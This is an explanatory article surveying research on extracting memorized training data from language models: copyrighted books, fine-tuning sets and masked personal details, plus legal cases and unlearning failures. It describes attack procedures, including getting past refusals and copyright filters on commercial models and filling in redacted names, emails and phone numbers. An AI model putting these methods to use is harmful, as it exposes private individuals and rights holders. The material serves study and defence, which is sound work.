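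They also distinguish an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. OpenAI could block the prompt with a simple filter or train the model to refuse it. But the memorized text would still be in the weights, and another prompt might extract it.

However, later training can make text harder to recover, and it may erase some of it. Al-Kaswan (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2-15B, a model for writing computer code, before and after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). The attack retrieved 54.9% of a set of extractable pre-training examples before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards. This drop doesn't show whether the model lost the examples or they only became harder to retrieve. In ChatGPT's case, the researchers had already recovered the passages by other means, so they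 knew that the model still held them.

### A flaw in one model

Nasr and colleagues noticed the behaviour on 11 July 2023 and recognized the output as training text at the end of that month. They reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix. OpenAI has since blocked the original attack.

At the time, the attack worked on no other commercial model the researchers tried. In a later test, the same kind of prompt made all 12 open models stop doing their task, but they rarely then produced training text. LLaMA 65B did so in fewer than 0.14% of cases. The researchers couldn't fully explain why ChatGPT was so much more vulnerable, but OpenAI may have trained it on the same data many times.

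Like the GPT-2 attack, it also gave the attacker no choice of whose data came out.

### What the 2025 version found

Nasr and colleagues tried the approach on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out after the original study. The model stopped performing its task in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the text that followed was copied. For $113, they recovered text from 23 training documents. The prompt did not work on GPT-4.

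They had much more success with fine-tuning, which OpenAI sells as a service. The customer uploads examples and gets a modified copy of the model, without seeing its weights. The researchers used 1,000 examples to teach each model to continue text instead of holding a conversation. The examples were either ordinary documents or passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT. They then prompted the modified models with Wikipedia snippets and ignored any copies of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows how many outputs contained at least one copied passage.

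| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA 2 70B, chat version | 0% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Fine-tuning cost about $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, although the researchers had special permission to fine-tune GPT-4. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model as well as query it, but anyone who can pay for the service can do both. The copied text comes from OpenAI's original training data, so the attacker doesn't need to have been involved in that training.

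Fine-tuning also let the researchers target particular documents. When they supplied the beginning of an excerpt from a published book, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 continued it exactly for at least 50 tokens in about 4% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in about 6%. They didn't know which books OpenAI had used, so the success rate for books in the training data could be higher. For passages they knew GPT-3.5 had memorized, the success rate was over 75%.

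LLaMA 2 allows a more direct comparison because Meta also released the version without chat training. Copied passages appeared in 9.6% of that version's outputs and 3.7% of the best fine-tuned chat version's, so fine-tuning undid only part of the effect of chat training. Nasr and colleagues think a stronger attack might recover more, but their results don't rule out that the chat model no longer contained some of the text.

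The older attacks also work poorly on newer open models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) tested chat versions of Llama 3 and found that one existing attack recovered no exact 50-token passages. Another, designed to counteract chat training, succeeded 1% to 1.4% of the time. A new attack that also uses fine-tuning recovered exact passages 2.8% to 6% of the time. When a few of the 50 tokens could be wrong, it succeeded 17% to 19% of the time on the 70-billion-weight model.

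## Extracting whole books from commercial language models

The longest passage that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT was just over 4,000 characters, about two pages of a novel, and they couldn't choose which text came out. Researchers who study book extraction instead pick a title and measure how much of it a model can output. They began with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because they could use the weights to calculate the probability of a passage instead of waiting for it to appear. A 2026 study recovered several novels almost in full from commercial models that return only text.

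### Measuring 200 books in open models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covers 14 models and 200 books. All the books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that was part of the training data for the Llama and Pythia models. The researchers picked 100 at random. The other 100 included famous books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of Llama.

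They cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, each starting ten characters after the previous one, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For every window, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The usual test for discoverable memorization takes only the most likely token at each step, so it gives only a yes or no.

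The two methods can give different results. Suppose a model assigns 100% probability to the correct token at 49 of the 50 positions, but at the remaining position assigns 45% to the correct token and 50% to a wrong one. The yes-or-no test records a failure, although an attacker who samples normally would get the exact passage 45% of the time.

An attacker can also use the probability to estimate how many attempts an extraction will take. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B had a probability of 35.2%, so about three attempts should be enough. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because the model has to give the right token a probability of about 87% on average across the passage's 50 tokens. A passage also meets the standard if the model is certain of 47 tokens and gives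 the other three a probability of 10% each (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* the models could output at three levels of probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. A character of text counts toward a level if it falls in the second half of at least one window that reaches that level.

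| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The results for most of the 200 books resemble those for *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B could output only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized nearly all of the Harry Potter book and of George Orwell's *1984*. An average over the whole collection is therefore a poor guide to how much of any one book the model memorized.

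A book's popularity seems to affect how much of it a model memorizes, probably because famous books are quoted and copied across the web. Training choices also seem to matter. Llama 3.1 70B could output 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of a given book than older ones.

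The researchers also ran the test where memorization was impossible or unlikely. On four books published after the Llama 3.1 models' training data ended, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these novels, the most probable of about 62,000 other passages had roughly a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated. They also tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. In a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could continue only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible and lines from a speech by Barack Obama.

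### From scattered passages to a whole book

Even 100% coverage would not let an attacker read the book. The test supplies 50 tokens of the real text for every 50 to be recovered, so the attacker would already need half the book. For the least likely passages, they would also need about 1,000 attempts and a way to tell which result was right.

The researchers therefore tried to recover the Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few characters of chapter one. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, and they added each new piece to the prompt for the next. They used beam search, which keeps several possible continuations at each step and picks the one with the highest overall probability at the end. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter heading.

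The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics. Beam search involves no randomness, so anyone with the same set-up should get the same text.

This was the most extreme case in the study. It also required control over token selection, which commercial services don't usually offer.

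### Near-copies count too

Exact matching misses text that differs from the original by a single comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the near-copies they could find. They counted a continuation as a near-copy if at most five token changes (additions, deletions or replacements) would turn it into the original. Their main example is a passage about "careless people" from *The Great Gatsby*, which they tested on Llama 1 13B.

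| Continuation | Token changes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in an ellipsis instead of a full stop | 1 | 14.8% |
| Exact text | 0 | 14.3% |
| Another variant | 2 | 6.7% |
| All near-copies found, including these three | 0 to 5 | 71.6% |

This passage fails the yes-or-no test because the most likely continuation ends with the wrong punctuation mark. The model produces the exact text in about one attempt in seven, but in nearly three attempts in four it produces something any reader would call the same passage.

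Checking every possible near-copy is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ by one or two tokens. Sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate for a rare passage can take about 100,000 samples. Beam search solves most of this problem. A near-copy of a memorized passage has a high probability at almost every step, so the search usually keeps it. Beam search takes about as much compute as 20 samples, but it can miss some near-copies, so its estimate is a lower bound.

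The share of passages that counted as extractable rose from 1.42% to 2.57% on Wikipedia articles from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, and stayed close to zero on articles written after the model's training. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, the method added 1,606 passages that exact matching had missed. The exact text of 80% of these passages could not have appeared under the sampling settings. Cooper and colleagues suggest the model may have learned from several editions with different spelling and punctuation.

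For a typical extractable passage of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 7B, the exact wording made up only about 28% of the total probability. A filter for copied text that blocked only exact 50-token matches would let the other 72% through.

### How much a model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a limit on how much a model can memorize, and therefore on how many whole novels it could hold. They measured memorization as compression. A model has memorized a text to the extent that someone with the model can store the text in fewer bits than someone with only a general knowledge of the language.

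It is hard to measure how much a model has memorized from ordinary text, because the model can predict much of that text from grammar and common knowledge. Morris and colleagues therefore trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. In a made-up example, each token is one of 2,048 possibilities, so it takes 11 bits to store, and a string of 64 tokens takes 704 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, storing the string using the model's predictions takes only one bit per token, or 64 bits. The model has therefore memorized the other 640 bits.

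The total amount a model memorized rose with the number of training strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text, so it could hold roughly 1/2,000 of that text. Even though text compresses well, no model of this kind can memorize most of its training data. But an 80,000-word novel is about half a megabyte, so Llama 3.1 70B would have room for tens of thousands of novels if it stored nothing else.

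These are rough extrapolations. The capacity measurements that Morris and colleagues list come from models with at most 6.9 million weights, about a ten-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 70B. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment that found only about 0.8 bits per weight in another family of small models. In both studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but the amount per weight depends on the model and its training.

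Capacity also doesn't predict which texts a model will memorize. Morris and colleagues found that when a model trains on more real text than its capacity can hold, it stores less about individual examples and more about general patterns. That fits the results for the 200 books, where models memorized very little of most titles but almost all of a few that appear all over the web.

### Asking four commercial models to continue

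Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, examined whether an ordinary customer could recover books in the same way. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They paid for access and worked only from the text the models returned, without token probabilities or beam search. They chose 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. All but *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* were in copyright in the United States.

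The procedure has two stages:

1. Give the model the start of the book's opening, usually part of the first sentence or two, and ask it to continue word for word. Go on only if an unbroken match covers at least 60% of the rest of the opening.
2. Ask the model to continue, again and again, until it refuses, indicates that the book has ended or reaches a set number of requests. Join the answers together and compare them with the real book.

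The researchers supplied only the opening of the book. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to get those models to continue the text.

### A score that ignores short matches

Any two long English texts share many short phrases, so the score counts only long passages. A program finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output, in the same order. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and throws away anything still shorter than 20 words. Then it joins runs that are up to ten words apart and throws away anything shorter than 100 words. The score is the number of remaining matching words divided by the number of words in the book.

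Suppose an output matches the book for 60 words, has one wrong word, matches for another 45, has six wrong words and then matches for 30 more. The first round joins the 60 and the 45, and the second adds the 30, so the passage adds 135 words to the score, which excludes the seven wrong words. An exact copy of 80 words on its own would score nothing, although it is more than twice the length that researchers usually accept as evidence of memorization.

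The score therefore understates the amount of copied text. It also leaves out passages that appear in the wrong order and counts repeated ones only once.

### Nearly all of one novel for $120

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
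| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The costs cover only the second stage. Claude was more expensive because Anthropic charged more for long conversations, and each request to continue made the conversation longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32% of three other books. Most runs on the copyrighted books produced 10% or less of the text. All four models failed the first stage on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel.

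A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% of Harry Potter, or about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter.

The table does not show which model memorized the most, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly reported their best run. They chose Gemini's settings by trying several combinations on the Harry Potter book itself, and the amount of text they recovered varied widely between combinations. Gemini's 76.8% is therefore a best case for that book, and other settings recovered more text from some other books.

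The result matters more as evidence of what the models contain and how well their safeguards work than as a way to steal a novel. The imperfect copy cost $120, and a reader could buy the book for much less.

### Refusals and output filters

Commercial developers try to stop copying by training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text and by running separate software that blocks output matching protected works.

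GPT-4.1 resisted extraction best because it kept refusing to continue. On the Harry Potter book, it stopped after stating that chapter one had ended. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more in a more persistent test that started again from the first sentence of every chapter, so the early stop doesn't show that the model had memorized only one chapter. In a brief trial on the ChatGPT website, they also extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they couldn't do reliably through the API.

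The other three models usually continued for as long as the researchers kept asking, sometimes through hundreds of requests. In the reported runs, Grok 3 refused only once, 24 requests into *1984*. Gemini 2.5 Pro never refused the opening request, but Google's copyright filter cut off some early trials, and the researchers chose settings that avoided this in the later runs. The paper's description of Gemini and Grok as needing no jailbreak is therefore accurate for the first stage, but Gemini did have safeguards to get past.

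Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before making them public. By the end of November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Does the output prove memorization?

None of the four companies has published its training data, so Ahmed and colleagues couldn't check whether a book was in it. They argue instead that a long, unusual passage must have come from the training data, and some of the passages they extracted are thousands of words long.

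Morris and colleagues' general objection that output doesn't prove memorization has little force here. They argue that a carefully tuned prompt can produce almost any string, as the test with Jalen Brunson's remark showed, and that a model can correctly add two numbers without having seen that sum before. But the requests to continue contained no information about the book, and nobody can work out the next 6,000 words of a novel by reasoning.

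A service that searches the web can also output copied text without having memorized it. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining regurgitation* that text copied this way looks identical to memorized text. Retrieval is an unlikely explanation for these results, though, because most runs drifted away from the book after a chapter or so, which would not be expected if the system were reading from a copy.

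The study's control is weaker than those for the open models. Ahmed and colleagues tried one novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and every model failed the first stage. But every model also failed on *The Duchess War*, which is in Books3 and could well have been in the training data. The control shows only that the method didn't produce a false positive on one new book, and the length of the matches is much better evidence.

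As with ChatGPT, the output can't show where a model learned the text, since a famous paragraph might come from a review or a page of quotations. For all but the four books that Claude produced almost whole, Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data.

### An attacker who already has the book

An attacker has to know something about a particular text to target it. Ahmed and colleagues chose books that another model was known to have memorized, and they had each book's title and opening sentences. They also had the full texts to compare with the output.

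An attacker without the full text would struggle to tell where the copying stops. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote fluent scenes with the right characters and events, but none of the output counted as copied. All four models produced such text. Even Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby*, which contained 97.5% of the novel, repeated long stretches. Someone who had never seen the book could easily mistake invented or repeated scenes for part of the original.

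The books are also far from typical training data, since popular novels exist in many copies online and a private letter may exist in only one. The study shows that a customer can extract very long memorized texts from a commercial model, but it gives little idea of how often this would work on a document that few people have seen.

### No published book tests of 2026 models

All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. No published study appears to have tested book extraction on a commercial model released in 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the newer models memorize less or have better safeguards.

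The closest later work is *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which tested 81 books on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. These models, from 2024 and 2025, all refuse direct requests for long copyrighted excerpts. After fine-tuning on other books by the same authors, they reproduced text from the test books word for word. This fits the earlier fine-tuning results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Why ease of extraction matters in court

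In the United States, the argument over training has mostly been about fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues note that in both cases the judges said the authors who sued had not shown that the models could output substantial copies of their books. Earlier that year, a court in Delaware had ruled against fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, mainly because Ross was using the material to build a competing legal research service.

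The results for the 200 books help explain why such evidence is hard to provide for a whole group of authors. No model in that study could output even 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff in the Meta case. Yet Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Coates, another plaintiff. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* concludes that class actions, in which many people sue together over a shared injury, are a poor fit for claims about memorization.

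The evidence was much simpler in Germany, where GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the models produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a named song. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the court didn't have to infer this from the output.

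On 11 November 2025, the court largely ruled for GEMA. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court granted an injunction and damages, but rejected a claim that the models had harmed the writers' reputations by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify the specific data inside the model that made up the copy, but the court held that it was enough that people could extract the lyrics. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what the models produced. MME (2026), another law firm, thinks the decisive factor was that simple prompts produced nearly word-for-word lyrics, rather than the training itself.

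The judgment isn't final. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was appealing, and no appeal ruling appears to have come out since. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges declined to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, although a related Hungarian case was already pending there.

At the end of July 2026, the same Munich court went further in a case against Suno, a music generator, and ordered the company to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still contains the work (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). They again treated memorization in the model as copying, which conflicts with the London High Court's ruling on Stable Diffusion.

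### One in a million conversations, or 2.6% of articles

How often models copy text is in dispute. In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, both sides asked the judge in September 2026 to decide the case without a trial. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 with word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012%. The news organisations' own experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words long.

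The news organisations' experts also tested the models directly with more than 250 million prompts. They got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The search of conversations measures how often ordinary users receive copied text while the safeguards are working. Most users never ask for an old news article, so the rate would be low even if the model had memorized every one. The direct tests measure what a determined person can extract, partly from versions that the public can't use. Neither measures how much the model has memorized in total. Even a tiny rate can produce many cases, since 0.00012% of a billion conversations would be 1,200.

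Cooper and colleagues warn in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that parties to lawsuits often cite this research without checking whether the evidence supports their claims. The warning applies to both sides, because a model that rarely copies text in conversations may still contain copies, and extracting a few books from a model doesn't prove that it contains every book in its training data.

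### If a copy is whatever people can easily get out

US courts have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper think that under current law, courts will most likely take a practical approach and find a copy only if extracting the work is "straightforward", though they consider this an unsatisfying policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper co-authored the studies of the 200 books, near-copies and commercial models, so much of the evidence comes from overlapping teams of researchers.

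Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, since a prompt of a few characters and about 100 lines of standard code are enough to extract it. Gemini 2.5 Pro might too, because it continued the book when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to judge because it produced more of the novel than any other commercial model, but only after researchers bypassed its safeguards. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* argues that someone who works that hard to get infringing text should bear some responsibility for it.

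The test would also let a developer change a model's legal status without changing its weights. For example, if better filters made a memorized novel hard to extract, the model might no longer count as containing a copy of it.

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on this, because anyone who runs the model can leave the filters out. The 2025 book study conservatively assumes a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B. If the model is a copy of the Harry Potter book and fair use doesn't protect it, each download could count as distributing another copy. Damages set by US law can reach $150,000 for each infringed work, and a court could order the model destroyed. The study finds no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but it questions whether lawmakers should protect developers who made training choices they knew would increase memorization.

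## Recovering fine-tuning data and personal details

The text companies use for fine-tuning is often more sensitive than published text, because nobody outside the company was meant to see it. A model that reproduces a Harry Potter novel mainly harms the copyright holder, since anyone can buy the book. But a chatbot developer may have paid experts to write thousands of questions and answers that would help a competitor. A hospital or law firm may fine-tune an existing model on its own letters, emails and case notes, which contain names, addresses and phone numbers.

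These datasets are also small, and developers usually train on them several times, which makes memorization more likely. Outsiders can rarely confirm that a model has leaked private documents, because they can't match its outputs to web text the way Nasr and colleagues did with ChatGPT. Researchers therefore study open models whose fine-tuning data is public, or fine-tune their own models on known records.

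### Giving a chatbot only the start of a conversation

Chat software puts markers around each message to show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Developers typically introduce these markers after pretraining, so a model has seen them mainly in fine-tuning examples. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the markers to extract those examples. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that start a conversation and open the user's turn, with no message. The model continued with a question, usually followed by an answer. They ran this prompt a million times.

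They then compared the outputs with the 939,344 question-and-answer pairs that OLMo 2's developer had used for fine-tuning and published. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing two lists gave a similarity score, which is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. They counted scores of 0.95 or higher as matches, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

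One output contained a multiple-choice question on the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with five possible answers. A training example had the same question and correct answer, 5184, but different wrong answers. The two texts had a similarity of 0.986 when compared by meaning but 0.699 when compared character by character, below the usual 0.9 threshold for a near-copy. The output also repeated a formatting error from the training example's solution, which shows 6⁴ as "64".

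Almost none of 100,000 outputs counted as near-copies under the character comparison. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this kind of matching finds at most a tenth of what the model reproduces in substance. They plot their recovery rates without giving a single percentage. The model reproduced examples more closely when similar ones had appeared earlier in training or when the dataset contained many versions of the same problem.

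A match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorization than 50 identical tokens. Arithmetic exercises come in thousands of similar versions, so a model that had learned the style could produce one that resembles a training example by chance. The main experiments don't compare the outputs with similar exercises left out of training. Ordinary outputs also score fairly high. When the prompt was only the marker that starts a new text, outputs scored an average of 0.857 against their closest training examples. Adding the marker for the user's turn raised the average to 0.892.

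### Questions the model was never trained to write

It is surprising that the questions came back at all. In this kind of fine-tuning, developers usually calculate the loss only on the answers, so nothing directly rewards the model for predicting the question. Barbero and colleagues suggest an explanation. If Q is the question, A the answer and η the size of the training step, one step changes the question's log probability by about

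η × ∇ln P(A | Q) · ∇ln P(Q)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the sum is positive, and learning the answer also makes the question more likely. The researchers present this as speculation and did not measure how often it happens.

The attack also worked on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than imitation of a text. The model reproduced some training questions word for word. During this training, the probability of the model generating some questions had risen from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

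Extracted examples may be useful to a competitor even if they aren't exact copies. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with a version fine-tuned on the original data. The first model did better on three of eight benchmarks and came within one percentage point on three more. It fell behind on hard mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and on following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). These results don't prove that the examples were copies, since training on a stronger model's novel outputs can also work well.

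Ordinary API customers can't run this attack as published, because commercial chat services add the markers themselves. An attacker would have to imitate the markers convincingly. Barbero and colleagues did not try this, but they cite research suggesting that it may be possible. The attack requires control over the exact input but doesn't use the weights, so it would presumably also work through a hosting service that lets customers send raw text to an open model.

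### Filling in masked names and places

The attack on OLMo 2 doesn't let the attacker choose whose data comes out. An attacker who already has part of a document can target more specific data. For example, organizations often release or share records after masking names, dates and addresses, and someone may have trained a model on the unmasked originals.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, an attack whose initials stand for "Recollect and Rank", assume that the attacker has the masked text and can query the fine-tuned model. The service must return token probabilities, and the attacker must know which public model the developer started from and be able to run it. The attack has two stages:

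1. Give the model the masked text and ask it to repeat the text with the blanks filled in. Do this 40 times, and use software that detects personal details to collect the suggestions.
2. Put each suggestion into the blank and measure how well the fine-tuned model and the original public model predict the text from that point on. Choose the suggestion with the lowest score.

Earlier attacks gave the model only the text before the blank and asked it to continue, so they didn't use anything after the blank. In "The shipment for [name] was delivered to 1234 Elm Street", the address is the best clue to the name.

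The ranking score is equivalent to

score = L / (L_public + b)

where L is the fine-tuned model's loss, L_public is the public model's loss and b is a constant, between 1 and 2.5 for most of the models tested. Dividing by the public model's loss favours details that became more likely during fine-tuning over those that are common everywhere. In this made-up example, the blank is a tenant's home town and b is 2.

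| Suggestion | Loss, fine-tuned model | Loss, public model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.49 |
| Lowestoft | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.37 |

The fine-tuned model alone slightly prefers London, but the attack chooses Lowestoft because the public model found it much less likely.

Meng and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on Enron emails, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and a set of synthetic texts. The attack's first choice was correct for 11% to 33% of the masked details. It reached 33% with Llama 3.1 8B on the Enron emails, where the strongest earlier attack had reached 19%. With the same model, accuracy on the court judgments rose with more context, from 23% for texts of 50 to 100 words to 35% for texts of 150 to 200 words.

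The reference model matters little. Ranking by the fine-tuned model's loss alone lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so an attacker who doesn't know the public model could do nearly as well, but would still need token probabilities.

It is less clear how much of the accuracy comes from memorization. The attack found places more easily than people's names, and a model can often guess a large city from context. Meng and colleagues do not report the attack's accuracy on texts the model never trained on. They also did not test any defences.

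### Models that fill blanks by design

A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps, using the text on both sides, rather than writing strictly from left to right. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) introduced one from Google that generates text up to four times faster than ordinary models.

Diffusion language models are trained to fill in redacted text. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two open diffusion models on 10,000 Enron emails. They then took passages from those emails, masked only an email address or phone number, and had the models fill the gap. They ran the same test on the models before fine-tuning, which shows how many details a model can guess.

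| Model | Email addresses, before | Email addresses, after | Phone numbers, before | Phone numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 1.4% | 40.5% | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| Dream-7B | 2.1% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 35.8% |

Almost all of the recovered details therefore came from the fine-tuning data.

An earlier comparison found that diffusion models leak fewer personal details than ordinary language models, but it gave both kinds of model only the text before the detail. Under the same conditions, Wang and Asokan also recovered fewer email addresses from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model (16.3%), than from LLaMA 2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size (35.9%). Giving LLaDA the text on both sides raised its figure to 40.5%. But attackers can also use the later text against an ordinary model, by generating 16 candidates and keeping the one that best fits what follows. This raised LLaMA 2's figure to about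 50%, so the diffusion models still leaked less.

Wang and Asokan suggest that an attacker might get redacted text from a partial leak or from a release ordered by a court or regulator. They describe their results as an upper limit. The masks in their test replace exactly the missing tokens, which reveals the length of the missing detail to the model. A black bar on a printed page would indicate that length less precisely.

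The same ability can recover a question from its answer. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on conversations and gave it only the assistant's answer, it reproduced the user's question word for word 3.4% of the time. The test covered only conversations in the training data, so it is not evidence that an attacker could recover questions that users ask later.

A company that hosts a diffusion model can reduce leakage by making the model fill in more tokens at each step or generate text in small blocks from left to right. Anyone who runs an open model can undo these settings. Further chat training reduced the recovery of email addresses but had little effect on that of phone numbers.

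### Whether a model can forget

A developer who learns that a model has memorized someone's details could retrain it without those details, but retraining a large model is expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result at lower cost by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft study, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on facts about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to remove the facts about two of them. The researchers recovered "forgotten" facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (December 2026).

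The methods scored between 0.765 and 0.999 on a standard measure of forgetting, where 1 is best. The researchers then had another language model write prompts to recover the facts and revise the prompts that failed. Some prompts appealed to authority, and others used role play or asked the model to complete a sentence. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response revealed.

| Unlearning method | Standard forgetting score | Tests in which facts came back |
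|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The study does not reliably show how often unlearning fails. Its 84.3% figure suggests that unlearning achieved very little, but the test covered only 40 questions on one small model and lacked an important control, a model that never saw the two authors. The researchers' main example is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose birthplace the model gave as Kuwait City, but a model could guess that from his name. The judge also counted a response as a leak even if it scored only 0.2 out of 1. When a person checked ten responses, two of the judge's "leaks" were plausible but wrong answers, and the judge had missed one real leak.

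*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, reviews studies in which light fine-tuning or compressing the weights brought back supposedly forgotten information. In Anthropic research reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of 23 models trained to forget hacking knowledge still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most questions they could answer before. A developer who tests an unlearned model only with ordinary questions may therefore conclude that information is gone when it is only harder to reach.

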